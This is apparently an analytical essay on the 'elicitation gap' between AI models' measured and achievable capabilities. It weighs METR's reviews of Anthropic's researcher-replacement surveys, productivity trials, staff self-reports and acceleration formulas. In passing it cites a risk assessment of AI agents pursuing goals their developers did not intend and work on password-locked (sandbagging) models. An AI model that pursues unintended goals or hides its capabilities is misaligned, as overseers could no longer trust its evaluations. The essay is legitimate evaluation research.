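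No published survey seems to have asked technical staff, inside or outside the AI companies, how large the gap is. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including some of its own staff, about how AI changed the speed and value of their work. The workers also forecast the change in value for March 2027, but by then they will probably have better models as well as better ways of using them, so the forecast can't separate the effect of elicitation from that of better models.

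METR's two large investigations inside AI companies had aims other than measuring this gap. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment, the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of its evidence, which includes about 15 interviews with key staff and internal surveys of how much each team thinks AI helps.

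The published findings from those interviews and surveys are about uplift. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that estimate is accurate, the model could be performing far below its best or close to it.

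METR's interviews may well have touched on elicitation. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. An inexpensive way to get much more out of existing models would surely count as such information, so the lack of public estimates from insiders is not evidence that they think the gap is small.

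### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has asked its staff a narrower question. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge Claude Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

This question is about elicitation, because the model stays the same while people improve the software around it. But it asks whether the model would reach a threshold, not how much it would improve. One extra tool might be enough if the model is already close to replacing a junior researcher, so a "yes" is compatible with a tiny gap. A "no" is compatible with a large one, because a model that starts far short might stay well below the threshold even with a scaffold that doubled the length of task it could handle.

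After a second round of questions, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In the first round, five had chosen something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It said it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

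Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffold work. Anthropic noted with these results that follow-up discussions had lowered the answers about the earlier model.

The rise from zero of 16 staff for Opus 4.6 to four or five of 18 for Mythos may come from comparing different kinds of answers, because the zero was counted after follow-up. If the Mythos figures are first answers, they should be compared with the five of 16 who initially gave Opus 4.6 a higher rating. In that case the share did not rise, going from 31% to at most 28%. It would be odd for a clearly better model to make no difference, so it is more likely that many first answers reflect how people read the question. If so, neither survey provides much evidence about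 elicitation.

Anthropic also listed faults that Mythos Preview showed in research work and said that better elicitation would not generally fix them. This is the closest a lab comes to a direct statement about the gap, and it suggests that the gap is small for this kind of work. Anthropic's researchers had used the model on real projects, so their opinion deserves some weight.

Still, it is hard to tell from a failure whether a better setup would have prevented it. Someone who read only GPT-5.6 Sol's moves on ARC-AGI-3 could easily have blamed weak reasoning, when much of the trouble was that the harness kept discarding the model's reasoning. Anthropic could test its claim by giving a team three months to fix the listed faults and counting how many remained. The result would be much stronger evidence than 18 people's predictions of it.

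### METR's review of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticizes the Opus 4.6 survey in detail. It examines Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and some unpublished background.

The answer options were one of the most serious problems. The lowest was "<50% chance", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as sixteen who each put it at 1%, even though a 45% chance would make the model alarming. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

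METR also doubts that the respondents could judge this well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity have made it sceptical that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their own work. It is especially sceptical of estimates of "the upper bounds of elicitation" for models that people haven't used much. This is a serious problem for a survey carried out around a model's release, when hardly anyone has had long to explore what the model can do. METR asks Anthropic to describe in future what access the participants had and for how long.

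The survey's wording may have led employees to give low answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections, and the introduction described the survey as "one of our main inputs" for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers the wording a minor issue, along with the small sample. That seems fair for the introduction, since employees would probably have guessed the survey's purpose anyway. The heading is harder to excuse, because employees could tell from it which answer the company expected.

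METR also considers the follow-up conversations a minor issue. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form, although the summaries METR saw gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But the procedure could distort the result even if every conversation was neutral, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. If someone else had misread the question in the opposite direction and chosen "unlikely" by mistake, Anthropic would not have discovered the error.

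One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The correction affects only one person, but "none of the participants" makes the result sound unanimous when it wasn't.

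Anthropic's report also left out the word "modest" when it described the scaffold improvements, which made the result sound stronger than it was. Staff who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may still think a large effort would succeed. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word and to make the missing answer clear, so it published a second version of its review that dropped those two criticisms and kept the others.

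METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, but METR thought it still needed evidence from outside the company. It pointed to its own evaluations of the model and to months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

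Public use is better evidence about elicitation than the survey was. Many people with different skills had months to build better scaffolds for Opus 4.6, and anyone who had automated a field of research would have had good reason to announce it, although an attacker might have kept it secret. This evidence becomes available only after release, too late to help decide whether the release is safe.

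Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, under an arrangement that METR describes as a pilot and wants to change. Since METR published such a critical review without redactions, the veto power probably did little harm in this case.

### From replacing researchers to speeding them up

METR also objected that a model that can't replace a researcher may still greatly accelerate research, and this turned out to matter more than the details of the survey. AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Respondents to a survey about replacement could then keep giving reassuring answers even as progress became much faster.

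Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic by October 2026, though AI had not taken over nearly that much of the work. METR, as quoted by thezvi, estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, though with significant uncertainty. But staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, so many of them might still say that the model can't replace a junior colleague.

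Anthropic's newer system cards include estimates of this acceleration. thezvi cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from one for a Haiku model. These figures are probably more useful than a count of yes and no answers for judging how fast risks are growing, but they are less relevant to the elicitation gap. AECI rises when Anthropic trains a better model, and a faster rise doesn't show how much better any one model could have done with better elicitation.

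METR and Anthropic also came to disagree about Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment on the new assessment, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

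In a public response to METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If a co-founder with access to all the internal data can't put a firm number on the speedup, individual employees probably can't estimate the elicitation gap precisely. The gap is harder to observe because people experience the speedup directly, but estimating the gap means imagining techniques that nobody has tried yet.

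OpenAI's clearest public claim about the gap, its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, is narrower and comes with a measurement. Others can check a claim like this by running the model with the same settings, which isn't possible for an employee's impression that a model is capable of much more.

### Claims about larger budgets

Several people outside the labs have said that models could do much more with larger budgets. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, argues that benchmarks often give AI far fewer resources than the people it is compared with. In one paper from April 2025, the best of three attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best AI agent, but the people had four times as long. Giving the AI less time may have been reasonable then, because the strongest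 models stopped improving after a few hours. joelbkr expects models from April 2026 to make much better use of extra time.

Its other example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. A person would probably need a few hours for each problem, which would cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent's run costs at most a few dollars. joelbkr thinks recent models would do much better with a comparable budget and might solve nearly all of the problems.

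It makes sense to base the budget on the cost of human labour. An evaluator can always spend more, so some limit is necessary, and this one marks the point where the model stops being cheaper than a person. A model that needs $200 to do what a person does for $300 is still worth using. But the size of the gain is a prediction, and it could vary enormously between tasks. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a far larger budget helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam and hardly at all on HealthBench, and WeirdML might resemble either.

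Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes on METR's assessment, gives a much larger figure. He says that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public, and can therefore do much more even with the same models. It is unclear whether he means the compute for one task or for a whole company. A company that runs thousands of agents on different problems will get much more work done without giving any single problem 10,000 times the compute. Only extra compute on the same problem would show that the model can do something harder.

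Even then, Wildeford's figure of 10,000 times the compute amounts to four tenfold increases. McFadyen and colleagues counted a gain of at least one point per tenfold increase as improvement. At that minimum rate, 10,000 times the compute would add four points. Some models gained much faster on some benchmarks, but we can't safely assume that those gains continue through a 10,000-fold increase.

Ordinary users may also underestimate a model because they rarely see it run with a large token budget. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's randomised trial, lists poor elicitation among the factors that may have limited AI's usefulness. The developers mostly used chatbots and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed and its chat on 48%. Normal use of these tools rarely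 took more than a few thousand tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed millions for a single run.

The trial didn't test what a larger budget would have achieved. The developers could have run many agents in parallel and had another model pick the most useful result, but they didn't. According to the trial's paper, small budgets also can't explain why other studies of programming found a speedup and this one didn't. Coding agents have since become much better at long tasks, so today's engineers have probably seen more of what a large budget can do. But in 2025, an engineer's opinion that a model couldn't do some task was often based on what the model did with a few thousand tokens.

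Claims about the gap can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Gringras and Salahshoor write that METR has shown that, for certain agentic tasks, differences due to elicitation are "much larger" than differences between model versions. But in METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training helped only about as much as a change of model, and METR's own work helped less. If this is the experiment they mean, their summary overstates the result.

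### The dispute over an overhang

People who think that models have a lot of unused capability often call it an "overhang". The LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that one probably exists already. A large overhang would be dangerous because a single new technique could suddenly make models that are already in wide use much more capable. Companies test new models before release, but nobody has to retest an old one when someone publishes a better scaffold.

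Aaron Scher argues, more cautiously, that evaluators can't establish an upper bound on a model's capability because they do only limited elicitation. This is hard to dispute, since a measured score is only a lower bound. But it doesn't show that an overhang is likely, let alone large, because without an upper bound the gap could be 1 point or 40. Arguing for a large gap requires evidence that further elicitation effort keeps producing large gains.

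One commenter under the LessWrong post doubts that better scaffolding could raise scores on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, by more than the difference between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The commenter guesses that most people familiar with scaffolds, including those at Cursor, would agree. Companies releasing new models advertise their SWE-bench scores, the commenter notes, but the makers of Claude Code and Cursor don't. If a clever scaffold could produce a huge gain, the commenter would expect a company selling scaffolds to boast about it. On this view, when a model fails such a task, it is usually because the model isn't good enough.

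The argument from advertising is fairly weak because Cursor's customers want help with their own code and may not care about a benchmark. A high score might also mostly advertise the model, which customers can use elsewhere. The claim about expert opinion is only a guess, but it would be easy to turn into a proper survey question. It is more specific than Anthropic's question because it includes a benchmark and a concrete size for the gap.

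Other evidence supports the commenter's conclusion better than the commenter's own arguments do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold as with a far more elaborate one. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex on its own tasks, which the commenter considers very similar to SWE-bench. Some differences are larger, such as the 15% that Epoch AI reports for Kimi K2 Thinking, but they don't suggest that a better scaffold would bring a huge improvement.

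The commenter limits the claim to benchmarks like SWE-bench and says that the importance of commercial scaffolds depends on what one is measuring. Results on other benchmarks support that caution. The scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder GAIA questions by at least 14 points, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by far more. The gap may also be larger on messy real-world work where success is hard to check, because developers have less to optimise against and evaluators would find it harder to notice an improvement. This is also where staff opinions are most needed, because benchmarks cover such work poorly.

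The same discussion raises a dilemma for anyone who wants to settle the question by experiment. Evaluators who make little effort may miss important capabilities and give people unwarranted confidence that a model is safe, but those who try as hard as the companies do and publish their methods help everyone make models more capable. Evaluators could publish only the scores and keep their best techniques private, but then outsiders would have to take the scores on trust. Evaluators who worry about this dilemma have the most reason to stay quiet when they find a very large gap, so published measurements may underrepresent large gaps.

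## How staff self-reports compare with measurements

Researchers have compared some estimates of uplift, meaning how much technical staff say AI helps them, with measurements. Nobody seems to have done this for estimates of the elicitation gap. The uplift comparisons are still relevant because the same kinds of people make both estimates, and both require a similar guess. A developer has to imagine the same month without AI to estimate uplift, and the same model with a better setup to estimate the gap.

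### The 2025 trial

The clearest comparison comes from a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought the cut had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

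The developers therefore overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. That figure is a share of task time, so it is hard to apply to claims such as "four times as productive" without converting it to speed. Taking 20% less time means working 1.25 times as fast, and taking 19% longer means working 0.84 times as fast, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The confidence interval puts this factor between about 1.3 and 1.7. If the factor of 1.5 applied to someone who reports a fourfold gain, the real gain would still be about 2.7-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor with other people and much better models.

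The trial gets so much attention partly because comparable studies are rare. METR knows of no other that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Its sixteen developers are a small sample from which to draw a general rule about self-reports. Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the result came partly from inexperience with AI, an explanation that would not apply to Anthropic staff (Kwa 2026).

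### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true benefit was larger than these estimates.

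METR's study ran into a problem because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because METR might make them do those tasks without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, for an average saving of 22%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%.

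METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR considers these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

There is no reliable experimental figure for late 2025 to compare with developers' own reports. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants, so it relied on self-reports to judge how far off its experiment was. That seems reasonable for the direction of the change. It is much less reliable for the size, for which METR calls its data only very weak evidence.

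### Speed and value among 349 technical workers

METR's survey of February to April 2026 covered far more people than the trials, but its sample was not representative. METR found participants through GitHub, university directories, X and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, while its staff and their contacts responded much more often. About 70% of participants were paid. The group included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers.

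The median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. This gap could arise if AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose an analyst without AI spends a 40-hour week on one report. With AI, the report takes 30 hours, and the analyst uses the other 10 to build a dashboard that would have taken 90 hours without it. Both tasks would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the analyst is working 3.25 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the report, the week's work is worth 1.1 times as much as before.

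METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer productivity surveys by thinking about the tasks they now do, which is the method that gives 3.25. Answers reached this way could be very high even if staff judge accurately how long tasks take.

Answers to the value questions also did not fully agree with each other. If someone would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work, one month without AI should yield about half the value. METR expected answers to two of its questions to follow this pattern, but found a meaningful discrepancy. Looking back, participants also put the value gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although experienced developers in the first trial, which was running then, were slower with AI. Both results can be correct because the people and the measure were different, but a gain remembered from a year earlier is weak evidence.

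METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the analysis. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but it also thinks that staff may have corrected too much or that their work may benefit less from AI.

METR then looked closely at seven people who gave answers of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. It couldn't judge the remaining two. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims, but its reviewers relied partly on intuition, which METR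 admits left much room for bias.

Another possible check is what people would give up for AI. The median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this broadly consistent with a large benefit, but weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and an employer gets most of the value of an employee's extra work. The question was also hypothetical, so the answers are self-reports too.

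### The fourfold claim for Mythos Preview

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated an average productivity gain of about 4 times over working without AI. According to METR, the figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model.

According to the same system card, some staff credited the model with large research contributions early in its internal use. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. METR had a similar experience with the seven extreme answers, except that Anthropic could see the work itself.

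In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the password-locked models, objects to the fourfold figure, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it means. Anthropic published almost nothing about how the question was worded or how long people spent answering it.

Greenblatt prefers a quantity he calls serial labour acceleration. It is how much faster Anthropic's technical employees would have to do everything, including meetings, coding and thinking, for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and keeping its AI assistance. An acceleration of 4 means each employee would get four hours of work done in every hour.

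His best guess for Mythos Preview is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He says his confidence in this is low, but he believes well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced the figure was 4, his median estimate for when AI will be able to automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

The fourfold gain that staff report and Greenblatt's 1.55 could both be right, because the two figures rest on different definitions of the gain. An employee may correctly say that last week's work would have taken four weeks by hand. But without AI, the employee would have skipped much of that work and done something more valuable per hour. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that staff overestimated their gain.

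### An estimate from the amount of code

Kwa tried to estimate serial labour acceleration from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Research takes more than code, so Kwa models its output as

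code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times as much research. The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up routine code more than critical code.

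The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's range to 1.84 to 2.08. People may also write code they barely need, or spend more time coding because they enjoy it.

Kwa estimates about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate is well below the 4 that staff reported and well above Greenblatt's 1.55, although he and Greenblatt are estimating the same quantity. All three figures date from roughly the same part of 2026, so model improvements are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

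### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a true fourfold gain for every employee would not make AI progress four times as fast. Staff also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Greenblatt has a rough formula for this. If L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases, research on algorithms and training methods speeds up by

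L^0.55 × C^0.45.

Doubling both L and C doubles the speed of research. If C stays at 1, making labour four times as fast speeds up research by a factor of only 4^0.55, or about 2.14, because people who work faster still have to wait for the same computers.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the remaining third to larger training runs, which he assumes faster staff don't accelerate. The overall speed of progress is therefore

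(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

With L at 4, this comes to about 1.75. With L at 12, the research term is 3.92 and overall progress is about 2.9 times as fast. The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Serial labour acceleration | Overall progress with exponent 0.3 | With exponent 0.55 | With exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
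| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The range for an acceleration of 12 is so wide that the effect on progress would remain very uncertain even if the staff report were perfectly accurate. Greenblatt also doubts that the formula holds once labour or computing power has grown more than about thirtyfold.

Anthropic expects faster staff to speed up overall progress much less than Greenblatt's formula predicts. It estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, which would mean staff working roughly 40 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles when staff work only about 5.3 times as fast, and a staff acceleration of 40 times gives 5.4 times the progress. He says the acceleration needed for a doubling would be about 8 times under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

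Greenblatt raises two possibilities and asks Anthropic to explain which is right. Anthropic may have a more pessimistic model of how labour turns into progress, or it may think that its poll captures a general impression and that people would have to say "40 times" before the real gain was large enough. If the second is right, Anthropic doesn't take the fourfold figure literally either.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

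By October 2026, the self-reported gain had grown to about 12 times for users of Anthropic's most capable internal model. The Indian Express calls this an average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says up to 12 times, a weaker claim. Both say the figure came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for individuals is not the same as the whole company speeding up.

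METR had better evidence available because its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The main public measurement is of AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, which grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster by comparison.

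METR itself judges that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team disagreed somewhat about this.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, near the start of the period.

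Outsiders can't check most of this because of the redactions that METR disclosed. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks Anthropic made the right decision. The 1.9 is a measurement in that it comes from test scores, whereas the 80% is a judgment by people who have seen unpublished evidence.

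### Why 12 and 1.9 are not rival answers

The 12 compares one person's work with a new model to the same person's work without any AI. The 1.9 compares the whole company's progress in two periods, and staff already used AI in the earlier one. Because the comparisons differ, dividing 12 by 1.9 doesn't show that Anthropic's staff exaggerate sixfold.

The reported gain and the measured growth also cover different periods. Staff reported the twelvefold gain in October 2026, but the growth in AECI covers the whole year before. For most of that year, employees had weaker models, and they built the newest models with help from older ones. They reported gains of about 4 times with Mythos Preview and about 6 times with Mythos 5. If all three gains were accurate values of serial labour acceleration, Greenblatt's formula would give overall progress of about 1.8, 2.1 and 2.9 times the speed without AI.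 The average over the year would then be well below 2.9, and perhaps not far from the measured 1.9.

This agreement only weakly supports the self-reports. If we run the formula backwards, overall progress of 1.9 corresponds to a labour acceleration of about 4.7, and the ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, correspond to about 2.8 and 10.8. The data would therefore fit a modest gain or an enormous one. These figures also assume that AI caused all of the acceleration, which makes them too high, and that the earlier period had no help from AI, which makes them too low.

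METR, as quoted by thezvi, similarly found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but challenging to interpret. A staff member's honest answer of "12 times" could be true even if the company's pace only doubled. The true individual gain could also be 4 times, with the polls badly inflated.

### A fixed task with two models

In a later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone then had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. This design avoids the main problem of METR's second trial, because nobody has to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit.

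People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't inflate the gain by moving to easier or less valuable work, because everyone worked towards the same goal and METR compared the time needed to reach the same result.

The 1.8 is a ratio between two models, so it can't be used to check claims about the gain over working without AI. It is closer to a ratio between two self-reports. Anthropic's staff put the gain from the best internal model at about twice the gain from Mythos 5, which is close to 1.8. This is only suggestive, because the models and people are different, but a near-doubling of speed from one model to a later one is at least not absurd.

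The pilot covers one task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work current models tend to do best. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. A larger version that also asked participants to estimate their own speedup would test self-reports much better than anything available now.

### Forecasts that were too low

Staff reports of 4 and 12 times are probably too high as measures of serial labour acceleration, but sceptical outsiders seem to have guessed too low. thezvi writes that Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's forecast fits his estimate of 1.55 for labour acceleration from Mythos Preview, which his formula converts to a speedup in AI progress of about 1.2. METR measured 1.9, and even the lower end of its interval,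 1.5, is above Greenblatt's forecast.

Greenblatt's forecast probably missed, but this isn't certain. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If part of that acceleration came from causes other than AI, the upper end of the forecast could still be right. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was also about a model from early 2026, so stronger results in October don't show that it was wrong at the time.

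Anthropic was also cautious in its official statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

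Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain in an informal Slack poll, while the company's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. The poll covered individuals and the report covered the company, but their purposes may matter as well. An answer in a Slack poll has no consequences, whereas Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

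METR's team had a different reason to expect small gains from AI. It had watched developers overestimate their speed with AI in 2025, and its staff reported the lowest value gains in the 2026 survey. Knowing about that bias may have made their estimates of their own work more accurate, but it may also have made them too slow to believe that AI was accelerating Anthropic. A 40-point error by sixteen developers using early-2025 tools is weak evidence of how much a company gains from much stronger models a year and a half later.

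## How much weight a staff report can bear

Suppose an engineer at an AI company says in a survey that a better scaffold would let the company's newest model complete tasks three times as long. That figure depends on which runs they have seen, what starting setup they have in mind, how they read the question, who else answers and what the company publishes. Each of these can make the gap look too large or too small, so reducing every reported figure by the same amount isn't enough.

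### What the engineer has seen

Successes are easier to remember than failures. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt. An engineer runs it once with the old scaffold, and it fails, then runs it five times with a new one. Even if the new scaffold changes nothing, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds. If the engineer remembers only that the old scaffold failed and the new one worked, they will overestimate the gap.

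Experience can also hide part of the gap. An engineer who gave up on a certain kind of task months ago, or who stops every run after ten minutes, won't notice that the model can now do such a task in an hour.

People tend to judge well when they make many similar predictions and soon learn whether each was right. Engineers who fix scaffolds get this feedback on small fixes, because they can rerun the test the same afternoon, but they never find out what the best possible setup would have scored. Their prediction that a fix will help therefore deserves much more trust than their estimate that the full gap is "three times".

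### The baseline and the question

An engineer who reports a threefold gap is comparing two setups but may not describe either. Suppose a model can handle one-hour tasks in a plain loop, two-hour tasks in the company's internal scaffold and three-hour tasks in the best scaffold anyone could build. The gap is a factor of 3 measured from the plain loop but only 1.5 measured from the internal scaffold. Lab staff use the internal scaffold every day, so they may report a small gap when most outside users face a large one.

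Staff can just as easily confuse a better setup with a better model. Someone who has spent a month with an unreleased successor may credit the scaffold with what the newer model does, which makes the elicitation gap look larger than it is.

Even a careful answer is hard to use if people read the question differently. Redwood Research lists four things that "productivity uplift" could mean: how much faster staff would have to work to make up for losing AI, how much larger the company would have to be, how much longer last week's work would have taken, and what fraction of the work AI does. These can differ enormously. If AI does 90% of the work, the company isn't necessarily ten times as productive, because people may still spend much of their time working out what to tell it. "Twice as good with better elicitation" is also ambiguous. For a model that scores 60%, it could mean half the errors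 or double the time horizon, but not double the score.

Even when a survey defines the quantity, respondents need time to think about it. METR thinks its 349 respondents might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer, and many complained that the survey was tiring.

### Who answers and who gets a second question

People who build scaffolds are the most likely to answer a survey about scaffolds, and they may rate scaffolds more highly than others do. In METR's survey, people who used AI more also reported larger gains from it. These users may have been more skilled or just more enthusiastic, and the survey results don't show which.

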